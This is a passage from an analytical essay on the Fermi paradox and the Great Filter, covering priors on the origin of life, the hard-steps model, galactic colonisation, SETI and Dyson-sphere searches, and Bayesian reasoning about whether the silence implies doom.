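Fodor is right that the result comes mainly from the range for $f_l$. If life started on every suitable planet, the other ranges in the model would leave only about a 10 per cent credence in fewer than one civilisation in the Galaxy. But the range for $f_l$ could be much narrower than Sandberg and colleagues made it. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, that credence would still be about 30 per cent, though the credence that we are alone in the observable universe would fall from 38 per cent to about 1 per cent. Fodor's complaint therefore seriously weakens the claim about the universe but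 has much less effect on the claim about the Galaxy, and the claim about the Galaxy is enough to put premise 2 in doubt.

Recent work on the origin of life has not settled how wide the range should be. *Pathways of early evolution from the perspectives of a riboreplisome* (2026) models the path to early life as twelve steps. The first two must happen without natural selection, and the model assigns them 40 and 25 bits of information, equivalent to chances of about one in a trillion and one in 30 million. A young planet full of reacting molecules could allow a great many attempts, so these odds might not make life rare. However, the 40-bit figure is an assumption. It is based partly on a 1993 experiment that found working RNA catalysts among 10¹⁵ sequences, and RNA that performs one reaction in a laboratory is far simpler than a living cell.

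*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* starts from a much more abstract kind of ignorance and reaches a bleaker answer. Its prior spreads belief so widely over tiny probabilities that, if the origin of life is the limiting step, it gives only 15 per cent credibility to life existing on at least one other planet in the universe. That figure mostly reflects the choice of prior, and chemists could replace it if they understood how life began.

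### The hard-steps argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life on Earth took about half of the Sun's main lifetime to appear. Evolution and the burning of a star are unrelated processes, so he saw no reason why they should take similar lengths of time. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On nearly all planets, it would then fail to evolve before the star burned out, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late.

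Carter supposed that intelligence requires n hard steps, each with an average wait much longer than the planet's habitable lifetime T. The chance of completing them all by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. On a planet that does complete them in time, the average time left over is

$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

Carter thought the Earth would stay habitable for about five billion more years, out of ten in total, which implies one hard step. Later climate models suggest about one billion more, out of roughly five and a half, which implies four or five hard steps. Published estimates tend to fall between four and six, according to *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020).

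On planets where intelligent life evolves, a step towards it that would take 100 billion years on average takes about as long as one that would take a trillion, because both have to fit into the same few billion years. Life's early appearance on Earth is therefore weaker evidence that life starts easily than most people assume. If life had started much later, there might not have been time for intelligent observers to evolve.

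Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) put the argument into Bayesian form in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Before looking at any dates, they treated every order of magnitude for the average wait for a transition as equally likely, from the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria up to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated these probabilities using the date of each transition, allowing for our only being able to observe a planet on which they all happened. The table shows the resulting credence that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of completing the transitions in time.

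| Transitions | More than 1%: before | After | More than 1 in 10¹²: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 51% | 5.9% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

The timing clearly shifts belief towards rarity, but the result also depends on the prior's upper limit of 10¹⁹ years for the average wait. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that fossil evidence can't be used to distinguish a very long average wait from an absurdly long one, so that depends on the prior alone. They found that, with three transitions, the limit would have to fall to about 40 billion years to give even 10 per cent credence that intelligence has more than a one in ten chance of arising. They consider a limit that low unreasonable when scientists understand the transitions so poorly.

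The calculation also assumes that our own existence is no evidence that intelligence is common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the result would reverse under the self-indication assumption, by which our existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

### Were the steps really hard?

Carter found it hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025) that the Earth's history provides one. For most of that history, the air contained too little oxygen for creatures like us.

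They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached a stable level above this only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed. An open fire needs about 88 per cent of today's level. Complex cells and animals can manage with much less, but even they probably could not evolve until oxygen became a lasting part of the air, more than two billion years after the Earth formed. On this view, humans appeared late because the planet became habitable for them late, and intelligence could be fairly likely on any planet whose atmosphere develops in the same way.

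The hard-steps model also relies on the apparent fact that each important step happened only once. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They think all five might be unique for reasons other than improbability. The first lineage to take a step may have filled every available niche, preventing later attempts. It may also have destroyed the conditions that made the step possible, as oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the atmosphere in which life began.

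Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* makes this plausible. The ancestors of plants and algae gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium only about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of just three species that descend from that event. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would recognise them as a separate case.

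Mills and colleagues concede that their five candidates are roughly evenly spaced through the Earth's history, as the hard-steps model predicts, and they don't claim to have refuted the model. A lack of oxygen also can't have delayed the first two candidates, since both came before there was much oxygen in the air. Life may have begun anywhere from 200 million to 800 million years after the planet became habitable. The rise of oxygen could also have been improbable, in which case the hard step would be geological instead of biological.

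Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that land vertebrates could not appear until oxygen was high, and that intelligence could not appear until there were land vertebrates. Under these assumptions both transitions look fast, which makes it more likely that intelligence is common. Even so, they still gave more than 60 per cent probability to rates at which a planet has less than a one in 10¹² chance of producing intelligence.

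This seems to me to be roughly where the argument stands.

An environmental delay is another possible reason for our late arrival, so it weakens the evidence that intelligence is rare. But it provides little evidence that intelligence is common, because a step can be both delayed and improbable.

More recent work has not settled the question. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes both models and concentrates on the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks. Carter proposed two similar hard steps, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

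### Almost none or almost all

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, argue that a moderately populated galaxy is the least likely kind. They borrow an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which a chemist adds an unknown compound to a long row of beakers of water. She should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if conditions were so close to the threshold for dissolving that small differences between the beakers changed the outcome. Kipping and Lewis likewise expect life or technology to arise on nearly all planets with the right conditions or on almost none.

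They back this up with a simple model of a galaxy with a fixed number of places that a civilisation could occupy. Civilisations appear in empty places at one rate and die out in occupied places at another. When the two processes balance, the occupied fraction F depends only on r, the birth rate divided by the death rate:

$$F = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

Civilisations occupy 99.9 per cent of the places if r is 1,000, and about one place in a million if r is one in a million. Kipping and Lewis treat every order of magnitude of r as equally likely, so F, the fraction of places occupied, is probably very close to 1 or very close to 0. They rule out a value near 1 because we see no sign of a full galaxy and because the Earth had no technology for most of its history.

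Searches for extraterrestrial intelligence typically cover 1,000 to 10,000 stars, so they have a good chance of success only if r is well above one in 10,000. Since r also cannot be much above 1, it would have to fall within about four orders of magnitude, out of a far larger possible range. Searching more stars would help little if r were extremely small. If r were 10⁻³⁰, searching all 10¹¹ stars in the Galaxy would have only a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of success.

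This argument depends on r having no known lower limit. The middle range covers about eleven orders of magnitude across the whole Galaxy, which is narrow only if r could also be vastly smaller. Kipping and Lewis justify the missing limit partly by citing an estimate of 10⁻⁷⁷ for the chance that a protein forms spontaneously, so their argument, like that of Sandberg and colleagues, relies on our ignorance about the origin of life. They also assume that the population of civilisations has reached a steady state, which would be false if one were now spreading across the Galaxy.

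Their result does not directly settle premise 2, because r can be small either when civilisations rarely appear or when they die quickly. Kipping and Lewis say that their conclusion is compatible with a Great Filter at any stage, but also that the reasoning about beakers extends to the fraction of worlds that develop technology. If it applies to p, then M is probably either less than one or close to the total number of suitable planets, and the intermediate case of 10,000 civilisations among a billion planets would be surprising. If M were instead 300 million, the silence would limit the chance of becoming visible to about one in 100 million. A pessimist who uses this reasoning to argue that civilisations are abundant therefore needs a filter that lets through far fewer than one in 10,000.

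The argument also assumes that a full galaxy would be full of observers. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) considers a universe in which full occupation would leave no observers, and notes that the argument does not straightforwardly apply there.

### What could settle it?

Telescopes that can analyse the atmospheres of distant planets could provide evidence about the earlier steps. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if astronomers examined about 60 suitable planets and found no sign of life, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 5 per cent of such planets have life. This would barely affect the dispute, because it would still allow life on 50 million out of a billion planets, and the disputed probabilities might be smaller than one in a billion.

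Finding life would matter much more if it had started independently of life on Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a second independent instance of any transition would rule out extremely long waits for that transition, although later transitions could still be hard. Mills and colleagues describe what astronomers should see depending on which steps, if any, are hard. If the origin of life is the hard step, signs of life will be rare. If the hard step is photosynthesis that releases oxygen, many planets will have atmospheres like that of the early Earth and few will have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, planets that are old enough will commonly have both oxygen and detectable technology.

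## Would we see the civilisations that survived?

The third premise is that any civilisation that survived would be visible by now. If we leave aside an AI that destroys its makers and is itself visible, q is the chance of survival, s, times the chance that a survivor is visible, v. The silence limits only this product. If 10,000 civilisations have reached our stage, we should expect to see one whether one in 10,000 survives and every survivor is visible, or all of them survive and one survivor in 10,000 is visible. An empty sky is equally likely in both cases, so it gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

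When v is below 3/M, the upper limit on survival, 3/(M × v), exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. But a tiny v needs as much explaining as a tiny s. If even one survivor in a hundred is sure to be conspicuous, v is at least 0.01, because it is an average over all survivors. With M at 10,000, no more than about 3 per cent of civilisations could then have survived. Hart's objection to self-destruction also applies to invisibility, because either explanation has to cover almost every civilisation.

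### Crossing the Galaxy

The main reason to expect a high v is that there has been ample time for a ship to cross the Galaxy. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cross it in ten million years, a thousandth of the time available. For comparison, Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, notes that the New Horizons probe passed Pluto at about 0.003 per cent of light speed, and that the designers of Project Daedalus, a 1978 study, thought a fusion rocket could in theory reach 12 per cent.

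Settlers would presumably stop along the way. In the simplest case that Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) consider in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, there is always another suitable star within range, and each new settlement waits for a time T before sending out a ship of its own. If each trip covers a distance d at speed w, the frontier advances at

$$\frac{d}{d/w + T}$$

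A trip of ten light years at 1 per cent of light speed takes 1,000 years, and crossing the Galaxy takes 10,000 such trips.

| Wait at each stop (years) | Time to cross the Galaxy (years) | Share of the Galaxy's age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 20 million | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 110 million | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 100% |

The waits would have to last about a million years each to explain why nobody has crossed the Galaxy yet. Even waits that long may not be enough, because stars near the Sun drift relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, and the fastest at about 100. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate that this drift would carry lasting settlements across the Galaxy within 300 million years, however slow their ships.

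Filling the Galaxy takes only slightly longer than crossing it. A single settlement becomes 100 billion after about 36 doublings. That could have happened by now unless the number of settlements takes more than 270 million years to double.

### Why one faction would be enough

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. They assumed that the part that does the copying could weigh 30 grams, including the AI that runs it, because an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, taken from a much more cautious 1980 design.

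The energy would come from a Dyson sphere, in practice a swarm of solar collectors around a star. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed building it from the planet Mercury. Each batch of collectors would power the mining of the next, so a project that began with one square kilometre of solar panels would take Mercury apart in 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers would then fire the probes, which would need rockets only to slow down at their destinations. The last two columns of the table show how long the swarm would take to power all the launches.

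| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | 30-gram replicator | 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Settling only the Milky Way would take far less energy. A 1,000-tonne probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed has about as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in three days. One probe would be enough to start with if it could copy itself, but the copying is doubtful. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and to automate any task, but nobody has yet built a machine that can reproduce itself from raw rock.

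If such probes are possible, a group within a civilisation could send them without the whole civilisation deciding to. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that explanations based on aliens not wanting to expand assume that all aliens want the same thing, or at least all those able to expand or to stop others from expanding. They expect that some human religious groups, space enthusiasts and utilitarians who want to spread happiness as widely as possible would go if they could. Criminals and persecuted minorities might leave to escape. A government that wanted to prevent this might have to send its own probes ahead to police the destinations. A civilisation with no wish to expand might still do so for fear that a rival species would get there first.

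Sotos's example of a million people who could each end their civilisation can be adapted to make the same point. If each could instead launch a replicating probe, with the same one in a billion chance of doing so in any year, there would be even odds of a launch within 700 years. A pessimist who relies on the first calculation has to explain why the second doesn't apply. The obvious answer is that destroying a civilisation becomes easy long before leaving it does. But Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation could launch probes as little as a few decades after acquiring dangerous technologies, and that extinction would have to happen reliably within that time.

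They also calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million other galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. If travel between galaxies is feasible, M should include the civilisations in those galaxies, so the filter has to be millions of times stronger than the Milky Way alone would require. Armstrong and Sandberg thought this weakened the case for extinction as the explanation and was therefore good news for humanity, but they acknowledge that it weakens the idea that we are the first just as much.

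However, a civilisation can expand without being visible. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it could take over the Galaxy discreetly by building a Dyson sphere around a single star and using the energy to send small probes to all the others. If the first probes to arrive also prevented anyone else from building, one early decision by a civilisation or an AI could keep the whole Galaxy looking natural. This is one of the few ways v could be tiny without many civilisations independently making the same choice.

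### Why survivors might stay out of sight

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, question whether any civilisation can keep growing exponentially. A population whose consumption outgrows its resources must eventually slow its growth or collapse, and some human societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not grown exponentially. If civilisations elsewhere face the same constraint, the Galaxy could contain slow-growing ones that haven't reached us yet, or the remains of fast-growing ones that spread and then collapsed.

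But a civilisation that collapses for good has not survived in the sense used here, so collapse makes s small, not v. The slow growers could make v small, but only if they grew extraordinarily slowly. If the number of settlements doubled every ten million years, they would fill the Galaxy in about 370 million years, even if the population of each planet never grew. It is hard to see how limited resources at home could stop a planet from founding one new settlement every ten million years.

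The explanation also has to hold everywhere. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that a civilisation could fill the Galaxy quickly and then switch to a sustainable way of life, but they infer from the silence that none has done so, which leaves the silence unexplained. In a later paper on the Great Filter, Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that any obstacle to settling the Galaxy must apply in every planetary system, because a single exception would produce a visibly settled galaxy.

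Settlement might instead leave gaps, or stall if ships had a short range and suitable planets were scarce. The model of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues implies that a frontier could get stuck if ships had a range of ten light years, stars stood still and fewer than about 38 per cent of nearby systems were suitable. But stars drift, so a stranded settlement eventually comes within range of somewhere new. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore conclude that any stall would be shorter than the age of the Galaxy.

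They do find that gaps can last, because settlements die. Once the frontier has passed, the fraction of suitable systems that are occupied settles at about

$$X = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{launch}}}{T_{\text{life}}}$$

where $T_{\text{life}}$ is how long a settlement lasts on average and $T_{\text{launch}}$ is the average time it needs to send out a ship when there is somewhere free to go. If settlements last a million years and need 900,000 years per launch, a tenth of the suitable systems are occupied at any one time. If they need more than a million years, settlements generally die faster than they can replace themselves.

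Earth could easily lie in one of the gaps. In one example, 3 per cent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, and there is about a 10 per cent chance that nobody has come here in the past million years. In another, settlements survive only in small clusters that keep resettling one another, and the chance is 89 per cent. Anyone who came much earlier might have left no trace that we would recognise. But if visits are independent of one another, a 10 per cent chance of no visit in one million years implies only a one in ten billion chance of none in ten million years. How likely we are to have found no evidence of a visit therefore depends heavily on how far back geologists could detect one.

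A civilisation that was much better at spreading would fill these gaps. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect that if settlements differed, those that spread fastest would dominate. More seriously, gaps don't explain why we see nobody elsewhere, even if they explain why nobody is here. If 3 per cent of the Galaxy's 100 billion systems were suitable and a tenth of those were occupied, there would be 300 million settlements, all of which would have to be hard to detect.

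Corbet suggests why surviving civilisations might be hard to detect. He assumes that technology reaches a limit somewhat beyond our own level, and that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations near that limit, perhaps 100,000. In his account, nobody builds Dyson spheres or powerful radio beacons, because these are impossible or not worth the trouble. He thinks progress may already be slowing, and cites research suggesting that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive, as well as the fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. This is weak evidence for a limit that has to hold for billions of years. He also thinks that a technological singularity may never happen, or that it would change the virtual world far more than the physical one.

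If the limit comes from the laws of nature, it would apply to every species, as Corbet says. But his limit does not rule out slow robotic probes, so he needs another reason why nobody fills the Galaxy with them. He suggests that explorers lose interest after meeting about 100 other civilisations and finding them much the same, and that they fear what their probes might turn into. At a thousandth of the speed of light, explorers would meet that many civilisations in about two million years, after exploring roughly 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy. Corbet says this may be the weakest part of his argument, because it requires every civilisation to give up exploring or never start.

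Corbet's numbers also imply that alien probes should have reached the Solar System, yet he says that finding an alien artefact here would disprove his hypothesis. If 100,000 civilisations each explored 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy, they would cover it 100 times over. Even if the first explorers in each region satisfied everyone else's curiosity, somebody would probably have come here. He can avoid this problem if civilisations usually detect one another's radio leakage before they send probes, a possibility he also considers.

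A barrier of physics or engineering is still the most promising explanation for a low v, because a single barrier would apply to every civilisation. Even a modest chance that such a barrier exists greatly weakens the case for doom. Suppose someone is sure that M is 10,000. She gives 99 per cent credence to half of all civilisations surviving and 1 per cent to only one in 100,000 surviving. She also thinks that either every survivor is visible or a universal barrier hides them all.

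| Credence that survivors are visible | Credence that almost nobody survives, before seeing the silence | After |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% |
| 99% | 1% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 90% |

Given the silence, it can't both be true that civilisations commonly survive and that the survivors are visible. How someone divides their belief among the remaining possibilities depends on their starting credences. They will end up thinking that doom is likely only if they started out more confident that no universal barrier keeps survivors from being visible than that near-universal doom is false.

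### What astronomers have searched

A radio search succeeds only if the telescope points in the right direction at the right time, covers the right frequencies and is sensitive enough to pick up the signal. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reports a 2010 estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues that astronomers had examined between 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of all the possibilities. The lower figure assumes that a transmitter lasts 100 years, and the higher one three billion years. If the possibilities were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined between a drop or two and 2,100 litres.

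*How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) makes a similar calculation. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues compare the result to searching a small pool's worth of seawater, finding no dolphins, and concluding that the ocean has none. A 10,000-litre pool would hold about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the ocean's water.

*Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that this kind of fraction treats unlikely signals the same as likely ones and weights high frequencies heavily. So the fraction is not the probability that a search would have succeeded by now. If aliens tend to use the frequencies and power levels that astronomers have concentrated on, the searches so far are more informative than the ocean comparison suggests. But they don't show that faint or intermittent signals are rare.

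Radio leakage is even harder to detect than a deliberate beacon. Corbet reports that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect leakage from a planet like Earth up to 200 parsecs (about 650 light years) away. If 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through the Galaxy and all leaked as much as we do, about ten would be within that range. The telescope could therefore soon test his hypothesis.

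Infrared searches look for much larger structures called Dyson spheres, which would absorb starlight and give it off again as heat. A star partly surrounded by one should be unusually bright in the infrared. Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers in Sweden, looked for such stars among about five million within 300 parsecs of us. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, labelled A to G, all small red stars called M dwarfs, and it later added three more.

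The heat might have come from something behind these stars. Hephaistos relied on an infrared survey from the WISE space telescope, which blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart. Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources within about five arcseconds of A, B and G in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024). Their sharper radio images, published in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025), showed that the source near G is a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre. Dust around such a black hole can produce the same kind of infrared glow as a Dyson sphere.

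The most recent study, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), compared each remaining star's precise position with the centre of the infrared glow. If the two don't match, the heat probably comes from another object. The study also checked deeper images for faint background objects.

| Candidates | Evidence that a background object produces the heat |
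|---|---|
| G | Confirmed background galaxy |
| B, C | Significant |
| A | Suggestive |
| E, F, H, J | Marginal |
| D, I | None obvious |

This does not make D and I likely to be Dyson spheres. Ren and colleagues note that this method can't separate a star from a galaxy almost exactly behind it. They also cite an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to account for all seven original candidates. If either D or I proved to be artificial, the pessimist's first premise would be false, and the Galaxy would probably contain thousands of other Dyson spheres.

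### From searches to survival

Suppose none of the candidates is real and, generously, that Hephaistos would have caught every Dyson sphere among its five million stars. At the same 95 per cent limit as before, the Galaxy could still contain as many as 60,000, because the search covered only one star in 20,000. But if a civilisation had spread everywhere and partly enclosed one star in a thousand, the search should have found about 5,000. The infrared data are therefore strong evidence against engineering on the scale of the Galaxy, but only weak evidence against scattered projects.

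Astronomers can also look for galaxy-wide engineering far beyond the Milky Way. Sandberg and colleagues noted that no known galaxy has a civilisation using most of its starlight. A civilisation that expanded at nearly the speed of light could be on its way here without our having seen it.

How much the silence limits survival therefore depends on what survivors do.

| What survivors do | v | Limit on s if M is 10,000 | Limit on s if M is 1,000,000 |
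|---|---|---|---|
| All engineer the Galaxy | About 1 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| One in 100 engineers the Galaxy | 0.01 | 3% | 0.03% |
| Each builds one Dyson sphere | At most 1 in 20,000 | None | 6% |
| All leak radio as Earth does | Close to 0 | None | None |

If M is a million, the pessimist's argument needs only one in a hundred survivors to remake a large part of the Galaxy, which is a modest assumption among thousands of independent species with many factions each. The argument fails if something stops all of them, such as a practical limit on self-replicating machines or a civilisation that arrived early and polices the rest. There is little evidence for either, but nobody has shown that a self-replicating probe would work across interstellar distances. Without such a demonstration, it is hard to justify a confidence of 99 per cent or more that survivors would be visible.

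## Does the silence point to dangers ahead or to hurdles behind us?

Suppose survivors would be visible. The silence limits only the product of M and q, so the relative probability of a small M and a small q still depends on how probable each was before anyone looked at the sky. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance of an empty sky if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

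### A worked example

An astronomer thinks that M is either 0.001 or 10,000, and gives 0.001 a prior probability of 30 per cent. She thinks that q is either one in two or one in a million. Whatever M is, she gives the lower value of q, which she calls near-universal failure, a prior probability of 1 per cent. As before, the chance of an empty sky is e to the power −Mq.

| M | q | Prior | Chance of an empty sky | Prior × chance | Probability after |
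|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 2 | 0.297 | 0.9995 | 0.29685 | 96.8% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003 | Almost 1 | 0.00300 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.693 | Below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.990 | 0.00693 | 2.3% |

Near-universal failure occurs in the second and fourth rows, which together make up 0.00993 out of a total of 0.30678. Its probability has therefore risen from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

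Now suppose she had given a probability of only 0.1 per cent to M being 0.001. The first row's product falls to 0.00099, while the two failure rows add up to 0.0099. The probability of near-universal failure is then 0.0099 divided by 0.01089, or about 91 per cent.

The silence rules out only the third row, in which civilisations are common and often become visible. Near-universal failure keeps almost all its prior probability, but the hopeful value of q keeps only the part that goes with rare civilisations. In terms of odds,

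$$\text{odds of failure after} \approx \frac{\text{odds of failure before}}{\text{prior probability that civilisations are rare}}$$

The result therefore depends on how probable the astronomer thought it was, before considering the silence, that civilisations are rare. If her prior probability was 30 per cent, the silence multiplies the odds of failure by about three, and if it was 0.1 per cent, by 1,000. If she used the 52 per cent that Sandberg and colleagues gave to our being alone in the Galaxy, the probability of failure would rise only to about 2 per cent.

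### Where the belief in existential risk enters

Someone who thinks existential risk is serious might lower q from a hopeful one in two to one in ten, but one in ten is still far too high to explain the silence if M is 10,000.

The belief matters only if it raises the prior probability of near-universal failure. The table shows the probability of such failure given the silence.

| Prior for near-universal failure | Civilisations rare: 30% | Civilisations rare: 1% | Civilisations rare: 0.1% |
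|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 27% | 92% | 99% |

The probability of failure ends up above 50 per cent only if its prior was higher than the prior for rarity. A 10 per cent prior for failure is a strong claim, because the danger would have to stop all but one civilisation in a million. Evidence that AI or engineered germs could kill everyone on Earth is only a small part of the evidence needed to support it. Choosing 10 per cent because the sky is empty and then applying the rule would count the silence twice.

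Evidence for a particular danger doesn't always worsen our prospects when added to evidence for a Great Filter. *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018) treats the filter and an unfriendly AI as threats of which humanity faces at most one. In some of its models, convincing evidence for both should leave us more optimistic about long-term survival than convincing evidence for only one. If the two threats exclude each other, at least one of the two bodies of evidence must be misleading. They exclude each other only if an AI that destroyed its makers would be visible from afar.

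### Three priors, two answers

The astronomer can change her mind about M if someone finds life elsewhere. Hanson and Bostrom thought such a discovery would be bad news, and Verendel and Häggström tested whether their conclusion follows from Bayes' rule.

They split p into two chances. Call them p₁, the chance that a suitable planet produces primitive life at about the level of an amoeba, and p₂, the chance that such life leads to a civilisation at our stage. If there are N planets, the probability of the silence is

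$$(1-p_1p_2q)^N$$

Finding primitive life on one planet multiplies this by p₁, while finding a civilisation at our stage multiplies it by p₁p₂. Verendel and Häggström then asked how each discovery changes the expected value of q, its average over the possibilities consistent with the evidence. They did not count our own existence as evidence, a choice that is still disputed.

They tried three priors:

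- **Independent and uniform.** Each of the three chances is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
- **Independent and log-uniform.** Each order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 is equally likely for each chance.
- **Perfectly correlated.** The three chances are always equal to one another, and their common value is log-uniform over the same range.

Verendel and Häggström introduced the second prior because the first, a uniform prior, nearly rules out extremely small values of p₁ in advance. If life can begin only when one particular long RNA molecule happens to assemble, p₁ could easily be below 10⁻⁵⁰, but the uniform prior gives that a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰. They admit that the second prior's cutoff at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is somewhat arbitrary.

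For 10²² planets, the three priors imply roughly these expected values of q:

| Prior | Silence alone | After finding primitive life | After finding a civilisation at our stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| Independent, log-uniform | 0.42% | 0.35% | 1 in 10²¹ |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 30 million |

The first two priors support Hanson and Bostrom. The product of the three chances has to be tiny, so evidence that p₁ is not tiny means that p₂, q or both are probably smaller than previously estimated. With the log-uniform prior, however, finding primitive life lowers the expected q by only about a sixth, because p₂ alone could easily be small enough to explain the silence. Finding another civilisation at our stage would rule out that explanation, and the expected q would fall far more.

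The third prior gives the opposite result. If the three chances are always equal, evidence that one is higher than we thought is also evidence that the others are. Verendel and Häggström justify a correlation by suggesting that some universes may be generally good at producing complexity and others generally sterile. They consider a perfect correlation too extreme, but show that the result still holds if the prior gives a little weight to every other combination of values.

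This is little comfort, though. Three equal chances whose product is about 10⁻²² are each about one in 20 million. Under this prior, our prospects are almost hopeless, and discovering life improves them only slightly. The correlation is also easier to believe between p₁ and p₂, which both depend on chemistry and natural selection, than between either of them and q, which depends on what a technological species does with its inventions. I therefore expect that finding life would be bad news, as Hanson and Bostrom said, but how bad would depend on the kind of life. Verendel and Häggström still see "some appeal" in the argument and call every conclusion of this kind highly tentative.

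### Why Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless

Bostrom wrote his 2008 essay while space agencies were planning new missions to Mars, and he hoped they would find no life. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit", he wrote. He reasoned that if life had begun independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the Galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the Great Filter.

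He thought the news would be worse the more complex the life was. If we found bacteria, the filter could still lie in a later step of evolution, such as the first complex cells. Fossils of something like a trilobite would rule out more of those steps. He called the discovery of a vertebrate-like fossil "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover", because it would mean that most of the filter is very probably still ahead of us.

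To see how the effect grows, suppose the astronomer's 30 per cent for rare civilisations consists of 15 per cent for an improbable origin of life, 10 per cent for improbable complex cells and 5 per cent for improbable later steps. Each discovery eliminates the hypotheses about hurdles that the discovered life has already passed. In the table, each discovery is equally likely under every remaining hypothesis.

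| Independent discovery | Probability that civilisations are rare, before the silence | Near-universal failure, after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3% |
| Simple cells | 18% | 5% |
| Complex cells | 7% | 13% |
| A civilisation at our stage | 0% | Almost 100% |

Finding bacteria on Mars would hardly change her outlook. But if she had put 29 of the 30 points on the origin of life, the discovery would raise her probability of near-universal failure to about 40 per cent. It would also weaken Sandberg and colleagues' case against pessimism, which rests mainly on our ignorance of how life begins.

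A lifeless Mars would be much weaker evidence than an inhabited one. If life started on one suitable planet in ten, any particular suitable planet would have a nine in ten chance of being sterile, and Mars may never have been very suitable. Evidence of rarity can also reassure us only so far. If the astronomer learned for certain that M is 0.001, her probability of near-universal failure would go back to 1 per cent and no lower. Bostrom similarly pointed out that even if we are the only intelligent species that has ever evolved, there could be a second filter ahead of us.

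### Life with the same ancestor

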